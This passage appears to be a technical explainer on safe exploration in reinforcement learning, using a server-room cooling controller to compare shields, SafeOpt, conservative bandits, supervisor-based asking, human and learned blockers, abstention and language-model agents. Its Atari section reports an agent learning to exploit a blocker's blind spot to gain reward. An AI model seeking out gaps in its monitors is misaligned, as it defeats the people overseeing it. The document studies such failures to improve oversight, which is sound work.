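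One example is a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before the agent can close it, so the shield blocks the agent from opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

The engineers can do the same for the server room. Suppose the temperature must stay at or below 30 °C. Ten minutes at setting 2 can raise it by at most 1.5 °C, and after a switch to setting 5 it rises by at most another 0.5 °C before it falls. The shield must therefore block setting 2 above 28 °C.

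The shield guarantees that the agent obeys the safety rule during and after learning, as long as the environment behaves in ways the model allows. In a simulated driving task, the shielded car never crashed, while the car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. The water tank's shield took less than a second to compute, and shielded agents found the best policy sooner than unshielded ones. If the shield replaces unsafe choices instead of removing them from the agent's options, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

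A shield fails if the model is wrong, and it does not protect against harms the engineers left out of the rule. For example, a rule about overheating would not prevent condensation from excessive cooling.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

Engineers who can't put firm limits on the room's behaviour may still be able to say how likely different behaviours are. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use such probabilities to require a way back. They imagine that someone recalls the agent at a random moment. Exploration is safe at level δ if there is a return policy for which:

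probability of getting back to the starting state ≥ δ

This probability is an average over the possible environments and recall times. The agent must use the same return policy in every environment, because it may not know which one it is in. If the way back is on the left in one environment and on the right in another, the agent could go the wrong way.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their algorithm instead enforces a stricter condition that is easier to check, so it may reject some safe policies but never accepts one whose safety falls below δ.

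They tested it with terrain data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. A simulated rover could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could enter a crater and be unable to leave. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed in 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
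| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. When the researchers used only an average of the possible environments to check whether the rover could get back, it did just as badly, even when they required a 98% probability of return.

A level of 98% still allows a 2% chance of no return, which is ten times the server room owner's limit for a whole year. Moldovan and Abbeel say their method can also require a return within a fixed time, which would limit how long the room stays hot.

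### Expanding from a known safe setting

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, present SafeOpt, which doesn't need a model of how the room changes over time. It needs at least one safe starting point and a limit on how quickly safety can change between similar settings. From a setting x that it already considers safe, it adds a setting x′ if:

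ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here ℓ(x) is the lowest plausible value at x, d is the distance between the two settings, L is the most the value can change per unit of distance, and h is the safety threshold. In the original method, the value is the reward. Later versions can measure safety separately from the reward. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reviews these versions.

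For the controller, the value could be the margin between the room's highest temperature and the 30 °C limit, with a required margin of 2 °C. Suppose the margin at setting 3 is at least 5.5 °C, and each step down in cooling reduces it by at most 3 °C. Setting 2 then has a margin of at least 2.5 °C, so the controller may try it. The margin at setting 1 could be as low as −0.5 °C, so that setting stays blocked. If trials show that setting 2 has a margin of at least 5.2 °C, the guaranteed margin at setting 1 rises to 2.2 °C, and the controller may try setting 1 too.

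SafeOpt estimates each setting's value with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the values of untried settings from similar ones and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Among the settings in the safe set that could be the best or could help enlarge the set, it tries the most uncertain one. With high probability, every trial stays above the threshold and the method eventually finds a setting nearly as good as the best one it can reach safely. It can't reach a better setting if unsafe settings separate it from the safe set.

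In simulations with 100 random functions and 100 safe starting points for each, SafeOpt very rarely fell below the threshold, while a similar method without the safety rule took a number of unsafe samples. But the proof needs very wide intervals around each prediction. After 100 trials, with a 5% allowed chance of failure, the formula gives more than 360 standard deviations in each direction, even under favourable assumptions. Engineers customarily use two or three, and the proof does not apply to intervals that narrow.

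The assumptions can also be wrong. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization* mentions safety violations caused by badly chosen model parameters. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites a study of isotope separation in which safe optimisation reduced violations by about 80% but did not eliminate them.

SafeOpt also treats trials as independent, but in the server room heat carries over from one trial to the next, so each should start from the same temperature. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) deals with lasting effects by combining SafeOpt's bounds with a requirement that the agent be able to return to states known to be safe.

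### Paying for exploration from earlier reward

A conservative bandit limits the total loss from exploration instead of checking whether each trial is safe. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, give the agent a default action with a known average reward μ₀, and require that at every decision t:

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

The left side minus the right side is the agent's budget. Suppose setting 3 is the default, with an average reward of 0.80, and α is 5%. Each decision at setting 3 then adds 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 to the budget. A trial with an average reward of r changes the budget by r − 0.76.

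| Average reward of the trial | Change in the budget | Decisions at setting 3 needed to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.76 | 19 |
| 0.50 | −0.26 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 (setting 2 with a clogged filter) | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 (setting 2 with a clean filter) | +0.09 | None |

Conservative UCB, an algorithm by Wu and colleagues, explores only if the budget would stay positive under the lowest plausible rewards. It assumes that an untried setting may earn 0, so the controller must use setting 3 for 19 decisions, or just over three hours, before it first tries another setting.

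With high probability, this algorithm meets the requirement at every moment. A simpler method that saves up the whole budget before exploring would multiply the worst-case regret by roughly 1/(α × μ₀), which is 25 here. Conservative UCB adds to the regret an amount that grows only slowly over time. In simulations with α at 10%, it eventually did almost as well as ordinary UCB. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that ordinary UCB and a variant that checked the budget only at certain times both broke the requirement, while the fully conservative algorithms never did.

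None of this protects against an unbounded loss. The proof assumes that average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no trial can take more than 0.76 from the budget. If one unit of reward is worth €1, the 5% allowance comes to about €2,100 a year. A burnt-out server room costs €200,000, which is about 95 times the yearly allowance.

Including the damage in the reward doesn't solve the problem. If a random choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the servers, its expected damage is €20, and about 500 decisions at setting 3 would pay for that. The controller could then make about 100 random choices a year, with a 1% chance of ruin that year, five times the owner's limit. It would also need an estimate of the risk in advance, because an accident that hasn't happened yet doesn't affect the average reward.

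Lasting effects weaken the method further. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when actions change the state, returning to the default behaviour may not rebuild the budget immediately. If the room has overheated, setting 3 will earn less than usual until the room cools down.

### Learning the limits by crossing them

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to the usual states, actions and rewards. The agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit. Suppose the cost is 1 for every ten-minute period in which the room overheats, and the limit is an average of 0.001. The controller may then let the room overheat in about 53 periods a year. The limit allows these periods to occur in a row, which would keep the room too hot for almost nine hours.

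Many methods subtract λ × cost from the reward and adjust the penalty λ as the agent learns:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (measured cost − limit))

The penalty increases only after the measured cost has exceeded the limit, so the agent usually has to break the limit before it learns to stay within it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that common methods of this kind generally do not guarantee safety throughout learning. Its method keeps violations within a bound with high probability, but only if the initial policy is safe. Otherwise, violations decline to that level during training.

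Learned reset policies don't need a separate cost signal. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains one policy to do a task and another to return to the starting state. Before each action, the system checks the reset policy's value estimate, which can represent the probability of getting back. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over. If it repeatedly fails to return, a person has to reset the system.

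In a small grid, a stricter threshold reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. In a simulated pushing task, the agent reached the same reward as with ordinary training, with half as many manual resets. A simulated robot running near a cliff needed about a tenth as many. But Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. This is acceptable if someone can put a dropped block back on a table, but in the server room the first such visit could cost €200,000.

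### Violations on real robots

Most of these results come from simulations, but *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) reports violations on real robots. The paper's filter, which works much like a shield, changes a policy's commands to keep the robot within limits on joint position, speed and force, and to prevent collisions. On a humanoid robot, a policy trained with safety constraints broke these limits 10.04 times a second without the filter and 0.80 times a second with it, a 92% reduction. On a robot arm, the filter eliminated violations.

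The figures show that training with safety constraints is not enough to keep a real machine within its limits. They don't show how safe exploration would be, because these robots were running policies they had already learned. The engineers also can't use these rates to estimate permanent damage, because exceeding a joint limit is usually far less serious than destroying the robot.

Other recent work does let robots learn on real hardware. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent's behaviour to be safe under several plausible models at once, and reports safe exploration in simulation and on a real robot. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the robot with simple geometric rules, and repeats successful parts of a demonstration when progress stalls.

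Safety restrictions can also slow learning, so a controller keeps using its outdated policy for longer. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an existing safety layer slows learning, especially early in training.

### Simulators and small-share trials

Engineers can also move the trials to a place where mistakes do less harm, such as a simulator. *SLAC* (2025) describes a robot that first learns a set of basic movements in simulation, with penalties for collisions, excessive force and sudden changes. The robot then learns its task on real hardware by combining these movements. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes policies that were transferred from simulation to a humanoid and a small drone without more training. The drone flew between its target points without collisions.

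A simulator can't test conditions that its designers left out. If it assumes a healthy pump, a policy that relies on setting 5 will look safe even when the real pump is worn. The engineers should block a setting that fails in the simulator, but they shouldn't treat success there as proof that the setting is safe.

Companies with many users often try a new version on a small share of traffic first. If 5% of users get a version that earns nothing, the company loses 5% of its revenue, the same limit as with the 5% allowance. As with that allowance, there is no limit on the harm to each affected user. A small trial may also miss effects that appear only at full scale, as can happen at Lyft, where all passengers share the same drivers.

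Small trials also reveal little about rare accidents. If a company makes four probes a day in each of five server rooms for 90 days without an accident, it can say with 95% confidence only that the risk per probe is below about 1 in 600. That isn't enough to confirm the engineers' estimate of 1 in a million for routine probes.

### What happens to the guarantees after a change

Engineers raise the exploration rate after a change, when the assumptions behind these guarantees are least reliable.

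| Method | What must remain true | Change that could break the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | The room heats and cools within the model's limits | A worn pump weakens setting 5 |
| Required way back | The assumed probabilities cover the new conditions | A fan failure makes cooling down much slower |
| SafeOpt | Each setting keeps the same safety margin | A clogged filter reduces the margins |
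| Conservative bandit | The default action keeps its average reward | Setting 3 starts to use more energy |
| Limit on average cost | Past costs predict future ones | New servers produce more heat |
| Learned reset policy | Its estimates of success are still accurate | Setting 5 can no longer bring the temperature down |

Shields hold up best because the engineers can allow for some changes in advance. Suppose they assume that a worn pump could let the temperature rise by 2 °C, rather than 0.5 °C, after the switch to setting 5. The shield then blocks setting 2 above 26.5 °C rather than 28 °C. This gives the controller fewer chances to explore, but the guarantee still holds with that amount of wear.

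Larger changes expose a weakness in Alshiekh and colleagues' design. If the environment does something the model rules out, their algorithm no longer counts anything that follows as a violation, so the shield permits every action. The engineers should make the controller stop exploring in that case. Such an event also proves that the model is wrong, which makes it a useful alarm.

SafeOpt has no such alarm. It never removes a setting from its safe set and never widens an interval it has narrowed. Suppose a clogged filter reduces the margin at setting 3 to 4 °C and at setting 2 to 1 °C. SafeOpt would still permit setting 2, although its margin is below the required 2 °C. The engineers have to discard the old data and measure setting 3 again. If the new measurements show a margin of at least 3.5 °C there, the rule guarantees only 0.5 °C at setting 2, and SafeOpt blocks that setting.

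A conservative bandit can be dangerous because it can use a surplus built up long ago to fund a long run of poor trials. After a year at setting 3, the controller would have a surplus of about 2,100 units, enough for 19 days of trials that earn nothing. Wu and colleagues have a version for changing environments, but it still requires the default action's reward to stay fixed. Capping the surplus would prevent such a long run.

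### Restrictions for the cooling controller

The server room needs a combination of these methods. Suppose the engineers use the simulator and maintenance records to divide the risk of 10 in a million as follows.

| Cause of permanent damage | Accidents per million trials | Restriction that prevents them |
|---|---|---|
| The room is already warm when a trial starts | 6 | A shield that blocks setting 2 above 26.5 °C |
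| Setting 5 can't cool the room quickly enough | 2.5 | A test of setting 5 before the trials |
| The main thermometer reads too low | 1 | A separate thermostat that can switch to setting 5 |
| Unknown causes | 0.5 | None |

The shield alone would leave a risk of 4 in a million per trial, or 0.076% over all 190 trials, which is above the remaining 0.06%. Adding the test of setting 5 would reduce the total to 0.029%, and adding the separate thermostat as well would reduce it to about 0.01%. The estimate for unknown causes is the least reliable. If that risk were above about 3.2 in a million per trial, the trials would exceed the limit even with all three restrictions.

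After an alarm, the engineers should proceed in this order:

1. **Check the way back.** They run setting 5 for ten minutes in a cool room and compare the two temperature readings.
2. **Measure the current setting again.** They use only data from after the change to decide which neighbouring settings are safe under SafeOpt's rule.
3. **Repeat the trials in the simulator.** They update it with the new measurements and drop any trial that overheats the simulated room.
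4. **Space out the real trials.** Each one lasts ten minutes and starts only when the room is back at its normal temperature. With one trial every 50 minutes, 190 trials still take about a week.
5. **Limit the energy cost.** They cap the saved budget at one month's allowance, about 173 units. That would cover all 190 trials even if none of them earned any reward.

If setting 5 fails its test, the controller should not explore until a technician has repaired the cooling system.

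## Asking a supervisor or abstaining in unfamiliar situations

Even with every restriction in place, the engineers expect 0.5 accidents per million trials from unknown causes. A technician might recognise such a danger in time, for example because they replaced a valve that morning. The controller can therefore ask a supervisor before it tries something unfamiliar. If nobody is available, it can abstain, leaving the decision to a simple, safe fallback.

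### Learning about a danger without trying it

With a supervisor, the agent can learn to avoid a dangerous action without first taking it. The supervisor names the setting they would use, and the controller uses that setting and stores the answer, so it never has to try the weakest setting to find out what would happen. The Heaven or Hell problem requires this kind of outside help.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues study an extreme version of this idea, in which the agent never observes a reward and learns only from the supervisor's answers. They want the agent's total risk of catastrophe to approach the supervisor's, and the share of decisions on which it asks for help to approach zero, as the planned run gets longer.

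To ask less often, the agent has to reuse old answers in similar states. Plaut and colleagues assume that this becomes less safe only gradually as the states become less similar:

|chance of avoiding catastrophe with the supervisor's action for this state − chance with their action for another state| ≤ L × distance between the two states

Suppose the engineers scale the readings so that a distance of 1 means a difference of 10 °C or the difference between idle and fully loaded servers. A state 0.5 °C away is then at a distance of 0.05. If L is 0.002, using an answer from that state adds at most 0.002 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,000, to the risk of the decision.

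This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose rate of asking the supervisor falls to zero, there are problems in which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the supervisor is perfectly safe. They divide the possible states into many small sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one. The agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one.

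For example, with a million decisions, 20,000 sections, 1,000 requests and L = 1, the agent has no answer for at least 95% of the sections. It has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess has an average 1 in 80,000 risk of catastrophe, but about 475,000 wrong guesses raise the overall chance to 99.7%.

The agent therefore also needs to know what kind of rule the supervisor follows. When there are two actions, the usual measure of how varied a set of rules is is its VC dimension, the largest number of states for which the set contains a rule for every possible combination of actions. Rules of the form "use the stronger setting above a certain temperature" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them uses the stronger setting at 22 °C and the weaker one at 25 °C. The guarantee holds if the VC dimension is finite and the states aren't too concentrated in a small region.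 It also holds for any sequence of states if the rules meet a stricter condition.

### The distance test

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes a more general version of the method. At each decision, the agent does the following:

1. It proposes an action, using a weighted set of candidate rules for what the supervisor would do.
2. It searches its stored answers for the nearest state in which the supervisor chose that same action.
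3. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. At random moments it also asks in familiar states, and gives less weight to rules that predicted the wrong answer.

Here ε is a distance, not an exploration rate. The search in step 2 covers only the supervisor's answers that match the controller's proposal. For example, if the controller proposes setting 2 and the supervisor chose setting 3 in an almost identical state, that answer doesn't count. The controller then asks the supervisor, unless the supervisor chose setting 2 in another nearby state.

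The random requests limit how often the agent disagrees with the supervisor, and the distance test limits the harm when it does. Together they give:

added risk of catastrophe ≤ L × ε × (expected number of wrong actions)

With L = 0.002, a threshold of 0.05 and 20 wrong actions a year, the added risk is at most 0.2%, which is the server room owner's entire yearly limit.

A controller can avoid catastrophe by always running setting 5, so Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to reward. They compare the agent's total reward with what the supervisor would earn in a separate run from the same starting state. If the agent burns out the servers early, this comparison counts the lost reward at every later decision. They split the difference into the loss from being in worse states and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. Over T decisions, the total difference is at most T +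 1 times the method's bound on added catastrophe risk. That bound approaches zero as T grows, so the average loss per decision does too.

This result holds even when mistakes can be permanent and the number of states is unlimited, and the agent needs no resets. But the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help shrinks slowly, in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)) when n measurements describe a state. The table applies this rate to one year of cooling decisions. It leaves out constant factors, so it shows only the effect of adding measurements.

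| Measurements per state | Share of decisions with a request | Requests per day | Increase in run length needed to halve the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 10 | 16 times |
| 2 | 16% | 24 | 64 times |
| 3 | 26% | 37 | 256 times |
| 10 | 61% | 88 | about 4 million times |

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use because parts of it require a lot of computation and it needs exact distances between states. They compare this second requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. They expect that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of requests for help.

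### What the guarantee asks of the supervisor

The agent comes close to the supervisor's performance even if the supervisor isn't the best possible operator, so it will be careless if the supervisor is. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes system needs a supervisor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better not to build the system.

Matching the supervisor also limits what the agent can discover. If the technicians always choose setting 3, the controller will learn to choose setting 3, even after someone has cleaned the filter. Plaut and colleagues review a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can eventually do as well as possible under an imperfect supervisor. The result requires a finite number of states and a supervisor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, so somebody in the server room would still have to try setting 2 now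 and then.

The supervisor must also follow a fixed rule that depends only on what the agent can observe. A change in the room can break this condition. If the filter clogs, a technician who knows about it may recommend setting 4 at readings where they used to recommend setting 3. The readings are still familiar under the distance test, so the controller doesn't ask the technician. After an alarm, the engineers should therefore discard the old answers along with the old reward data. A pressure sensor on the filter would make this unnecessary for clogging, because a clog would then produce unfamiliar readings.

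### Mentee: handing exploration to the supervisor

Mentee, the agent Cohen and colleagues propose in response to their own result on the dangers of endless exploration, instead hands control to the supervisor for whole stretches of exploration. The rest of the time, it follows the plan with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs, which it updates by Bayes' rule.

How often it hands over depends on how much it expects to learn. It compares its beliefs now with the beliefs it expects to hold after watching the supervisor act for m steps, both about the environment and about how the supervisor behaves. If G(m, k) is the information it expected from such a stretch k steps ago, then:

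probability of handing over = sum over m ≥ 1 and k from 0 to m − 1 of [1/(m² × (m + 1))] × min(1, η × G(m, k)/m)

The constant η sets how readily the agent defers. The fractions in front add up to 1, so the result is a valid probability. Because the formula includes recent values of G, a stretch that looked informative when it began is likely to continue.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of handing control to its supervisor falls to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the supervisor. The probability falls because the agent starts with a limited amount of uncertainty. If it starts with 100 bits, it can't expect to gain 0.1 bits of information from each of more than 1,000 separate stretches.

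They tested an approximate version on a grid of 100 cells with reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The supervisor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the supervisor and than three agents that explored on their own. It deferred on 6.7% of its steps. At that rate, the cooling controller would defer on about ten decisions a day. Outperforming the supervisor is an advantage over imitation, but an agent can easily keep accurate beliefs about a small grid with a simple set of possible contents.

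Mentee explores safely, but Cohen and colleagues warn that it could still destroy itself while following its own plan if it generalises wrongly from what it has seen. They also compare handing control to the supervisor with letting the agent act and blocking its dangerous choices. Blocking interferes less and is the better solution if the supervisor can recognise danger as it arises. However, they argue that in complex environments people may avoid a dangerous course of action only because it would never occur to them, and may not recognise the danger when an agent proposes it.

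### Human blocking in three Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues ran an early test of blocking. A person watched an agent learn a slowed-down video game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and penalized the agent. The researchers then trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate these decisions. The blocker took over from the person and stayed on permanently while the game ran at normal speed.

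| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong blocker also worked on other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. But in all three games, the person only had to spot a catastrophe that a single action could still prevent. In the server room, the dangerous choice may come an hour before the damage.

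In the game Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then replays part of the easy first level. An early version of the learned blocker worked well until the agent had played 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait to be killed in the top right corner, a position the blocker didn't classify as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. An agent that learns from reward can therefore end up searching for its blocker's mistakes.

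### Why the blocker has to stay on

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that were free to cause catastrophes but received large penalties for them. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, the researchers took an agent that had mastered Pong under the blocker and counted its attempts to enter the forbidden zone.

| Catastrophic attempts per game | Learning on | Learning off |
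|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes its most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning. Switching off learning cut the attempts by three-quarters, and removing the randomness as well stopped them completely. The researchers conclude that the main cause was forgetting. Once an agent avoids the zone, its new experience contains no penalties, and further training can overwrite what it learned there. In the trained agent, the probability of a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

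A low exploration rate therefore doesn't prove that a network that keeps learning has become safe, and a clean record doesn't justify removing its blocker. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect, with safety violations rising after they reset networks. This is less of a risk for a controller that keeps its estimates in a table, because its estimate for a setting changes only when it uses that setting. The rates in the Pong result come from one game and one 2017 learning method, so they won't carry over to other systems.

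Later work adds a way to decide when human attention is needed. Saunders and colleagues suggested that the person could take breaks while the agent was in familiar situations, as long as the system never missed a new danger. Plaut and colleagues' distance test provably does this, but only if the distances are exact. In practice a learned detector would have to estimate them, and it could have blind spots like the Road Runner blocker's. Unlike an ordinary reward-driven controller, Plaut and colleagues' agent has no reward that would lead it towards such blind spots, because it learns only from the supervisor's answers.

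### How much work the supervisor gets

The simplest policy for the server room is to require approval for every exploratory action. The controller makes 144 decisions a day. Suppose a supervisor needs five minutes to check the readings and answer.

| Exploration | Requests per day | Supervisor's time per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of decisions | 0.7 | 4 minutes |
| Routine probes of setting 2 | 4 | 20 minutes |
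| 190 extra trials in the week after an alarm | 27 | 2.3 hours |
| 30% of decisions | 43 | 3.6 hours |

Raising the rate from 0.5% to 30% increases the supervisor's work from an occasional message to almost half a working day, and about 14 of the 43 daily requests would arrive between 10 pm and 6 am. A company with 100 rooms would get 72 requests a day at the low rate, or six hours of work. If a heatwave set off a 30% burst in every room at once, the company would get 4,320 requests a day and need 45 people working eight-hour shifts to answer them.

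A learned blocker could take over much of this, but it needs examples of danger. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time required as:

time = (time per decision) × (decisions per catastrophic attempt) × (catastrophic attempts needed for training)

In Pong, the supervisor spent 0.8 seconds on each decision and one decision in 166 was a catastrophic attempt, so collecting 120 examples of such attempts took about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one decision in 100,000 was a catastrophic attempt, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days. If one in 10,000 of the controller's random choices is dangerous, a supervisor who spends one minute on each choice would need 20,000 hours to see 120 dangerous ones. The engineers would do better to create dangerous situations in the simulator and train the blocker there.

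### Delay and mistakes

Some requests can wait longer than others for an answer. If the controller asks to try setting 2, it can keep its usual setting until the supervisor answers, even if that takes until tomorrow. Saunders and colleagues mention this arrangement, in which the system blocks an unfamiliar action and a person reviews it later. The room may be warmer by the time the approval arrives, so the supervisor should attach conditions to it, such as "setting 2 for ten minutes, below 24 °C and below 60% load".

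A sudden heatwave is different because the controller has to choose a setting within ten minutes, whether or not anyone replies. It therefore needs a fallback, and Setting 5 is the obvious choice if it has passed its recent test.

Supervisors also make mistakes. After the early Road Runner blocker failed, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting label errors in its 20,000 training frames. The retrained blocker let through one-twentieth as many deaths. Two of the researchers had acted as overseers, in sessions of a few hours. The experiment doesn't show whether tiredness caused the errors, but a person who answers 43 requests a day for two weeks has more opportunity to become tired or careless.

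The earlier example of four two-week bursts involved 2,642 exploratory actions a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of permanent damage.

| Share of dangerous requests the supervisor stops | Yearly chance of permanent damage |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 2.6% |
| 99.2% | 0.2% |

Stopping 99.2% of dangerous requests would be very hard, because the supervisor would rarely see one. At 43 requests a day, a dangerous one would arrive about every 230 days, and at 0.7 a day, about every 38 years. Someone who approved everything without looking would be right 99.99% of the time. The engineers can measure the supervisor's attention by mixing in dangerous test requests that the controller can't carry out. The supervisor would have to stop about 300 test requests without a miss to show with 95% confidence that they stop at least 99% of dangerous requests.

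Approval therefore works best when used in addition to the restrictions. The engineers can also reduce the number of requests by asking for approval once per group of similar trials. If they sort the 190 trials after an alarm into 12 combinations of temperature and load, the supervisor has only 12 requests to consider and can spend an hour on a difficult one.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

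Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that giving each deployed system a human supervisor may become impractical as the number of systems grows. They study an agent that can only commit, which means following a policy it already has, or abstain. For the cooling controller, committing could mean using its learned policy, and abstaining could mean handing over to a plain thermostat that keeps the room cool but uses more energy.

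Abstaining always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. Committing is worthwhile in the most familiar situation, which is at distance 0. An agent that abstains learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

Their first theorem shows why the agent has to consider how unfamiliar a situation is before it experiments. Suppose very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, and that the reward for committing is 1 − L × distance. An agent that always commits at its first decision then has an expected regret of at least:

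L × (average distance) − 1 = infinity

The same holds if the agent commits with a fixed probability, as in ε-greedy choice, or if it first abstains for a fixed number of decisions. UCB1 is also affected because it starts by trying every action once.

The second theorem shows that caution can't always succeed. Suppose the agent makes T decisions, all at distance T. In one world, committing always earns 1. In the other, it earns 1 − L × T. The agent can't tell which world it is in until it commits. If it ever commits, it loses L × T − 1 in the bad world. If it never does, it misses a total reward of T in the good world. When both worlds are equally likely, its expected regret is at least the smaller of (L × T − 1)/2 and T/2. Both grow in proportion to T, so no agent can guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero.

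Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm does make progress:

1. It draws a trusted region around the most familiar situation, with a radius of ln T, and always abstains outside it.
2. It divides the region into small boxes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)), where n is the number of measurements.
3. In each box it commits and averages the rewards, until even an optimistic estimate for the box is below zero. From then on it always abstains there.

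For any fixed distribution of situations, the average loss shrinks to zero as T grows. Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with a single measurement and up to 500,000 decisions. Their algorithm did well in all four cases they tried. A version of UCB1 did well in three but had enormous losses in the fourth, where extreme situations were common and committing in them led to large losses.

Adding measurements quickly makes the method impractical. For a year of cooling decisions, the trusted region contains about 800 boxes with one measurement, 85,000 with two and 3.7 million with three. The controller makes only 52,560 decisions in that time, so with three measurements (temperature, load and weather) it would have no experience in almost every box. Liaw and Plaut note that the algorithm could be improved, because it doesn't use experience from one box to learn about neighbouring boxes.

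The trusted region is also less safe than its name suggests. The agent commits in every new box it meets there, protected only by the fact that a loss can't be much more than L times the radius. The radius grows with the planned length of the run, because a longer run gives the agent more time to make up for a larger loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is permanent in every case. A server room owner who can't afford to lose €200,000 this year would have to set the radius according to that limit. The algorithm also needs to know L and the amount of noise in advance.

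The guarantee assumes that the distribution of situations and the rewards stay the same. If a worn pump makes committing harmful in some box, the agent abstains there permanently, even after a technician repairs the pump. Like an agent with an exploration rate of zero, it can't discover that committing is now safe. The engineers would have to reopen the box after the repair, or let the controller retest it occasionally under the shield.

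## Exploration by language-model agents that use tools

The cooling controller has five settings, so the engineers can say exactly which actions are exploratory and how often they occur. An agent built on a language model acts by writing text, and some of that text calls tools, which are programs that read files, run commands, change databases or send messages. Nobody can list everything the agent might write, and it usually has no ε to set how often it explores.

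Suppose the engineers use such an agent to maintain the controller's software, and the nightly retraining has stopped with an error. The agent has rerun the job three times and got the same error each time. The engineers want it to try something different without destroying anything.

### Why random words are not random actions

The closest counterpart to ε is the sampling temperature τ, which controls how randomly the model picks each token under the softmax rule. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), this randomness does not systematically encourage deep exploration.

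At a higher temperature, the stuck agent might write "I'll restart the retraining" or "Let me try the job once more" instead of "I'll run it again", but the computer would receive the same command each time. Even if ten such sentences were equally likely, they would all lead to the same action, so the agent's exploration rate would still be zero.

A difference of one token can also matter a great deal. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, give the example of "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box". In the server room, the agent might want to delete the folder of temporary files inside the retraining folder. If it leaves off the last part of the folder's name, it deletes the whole retraining folder, including the controller's records. Suppose the model has only these two continuations to choose from, and at a temperature of 1 the right one is 1,000 times as likely.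 At other temperatures:

P(wrong) / P(right) = (1/1,000)^(1/τ)

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 increases the risk of this accident from about 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 100, a factor of about 190. The agent may still have no new idea about the error.

Gurjar and colleagues measured the effect of temperature on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One test was a bandit problem with five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time, while each of the others did so 40% of the time. The other was TextWorld, a set of text games in which the agent types commands to find ingredients and follow recipes.

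| Method | Choices of the best button | Score in TextWorld (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 10% | 39 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 10% | 31 |
| Temperature 1 | 13% | 14 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 68% | 0 |
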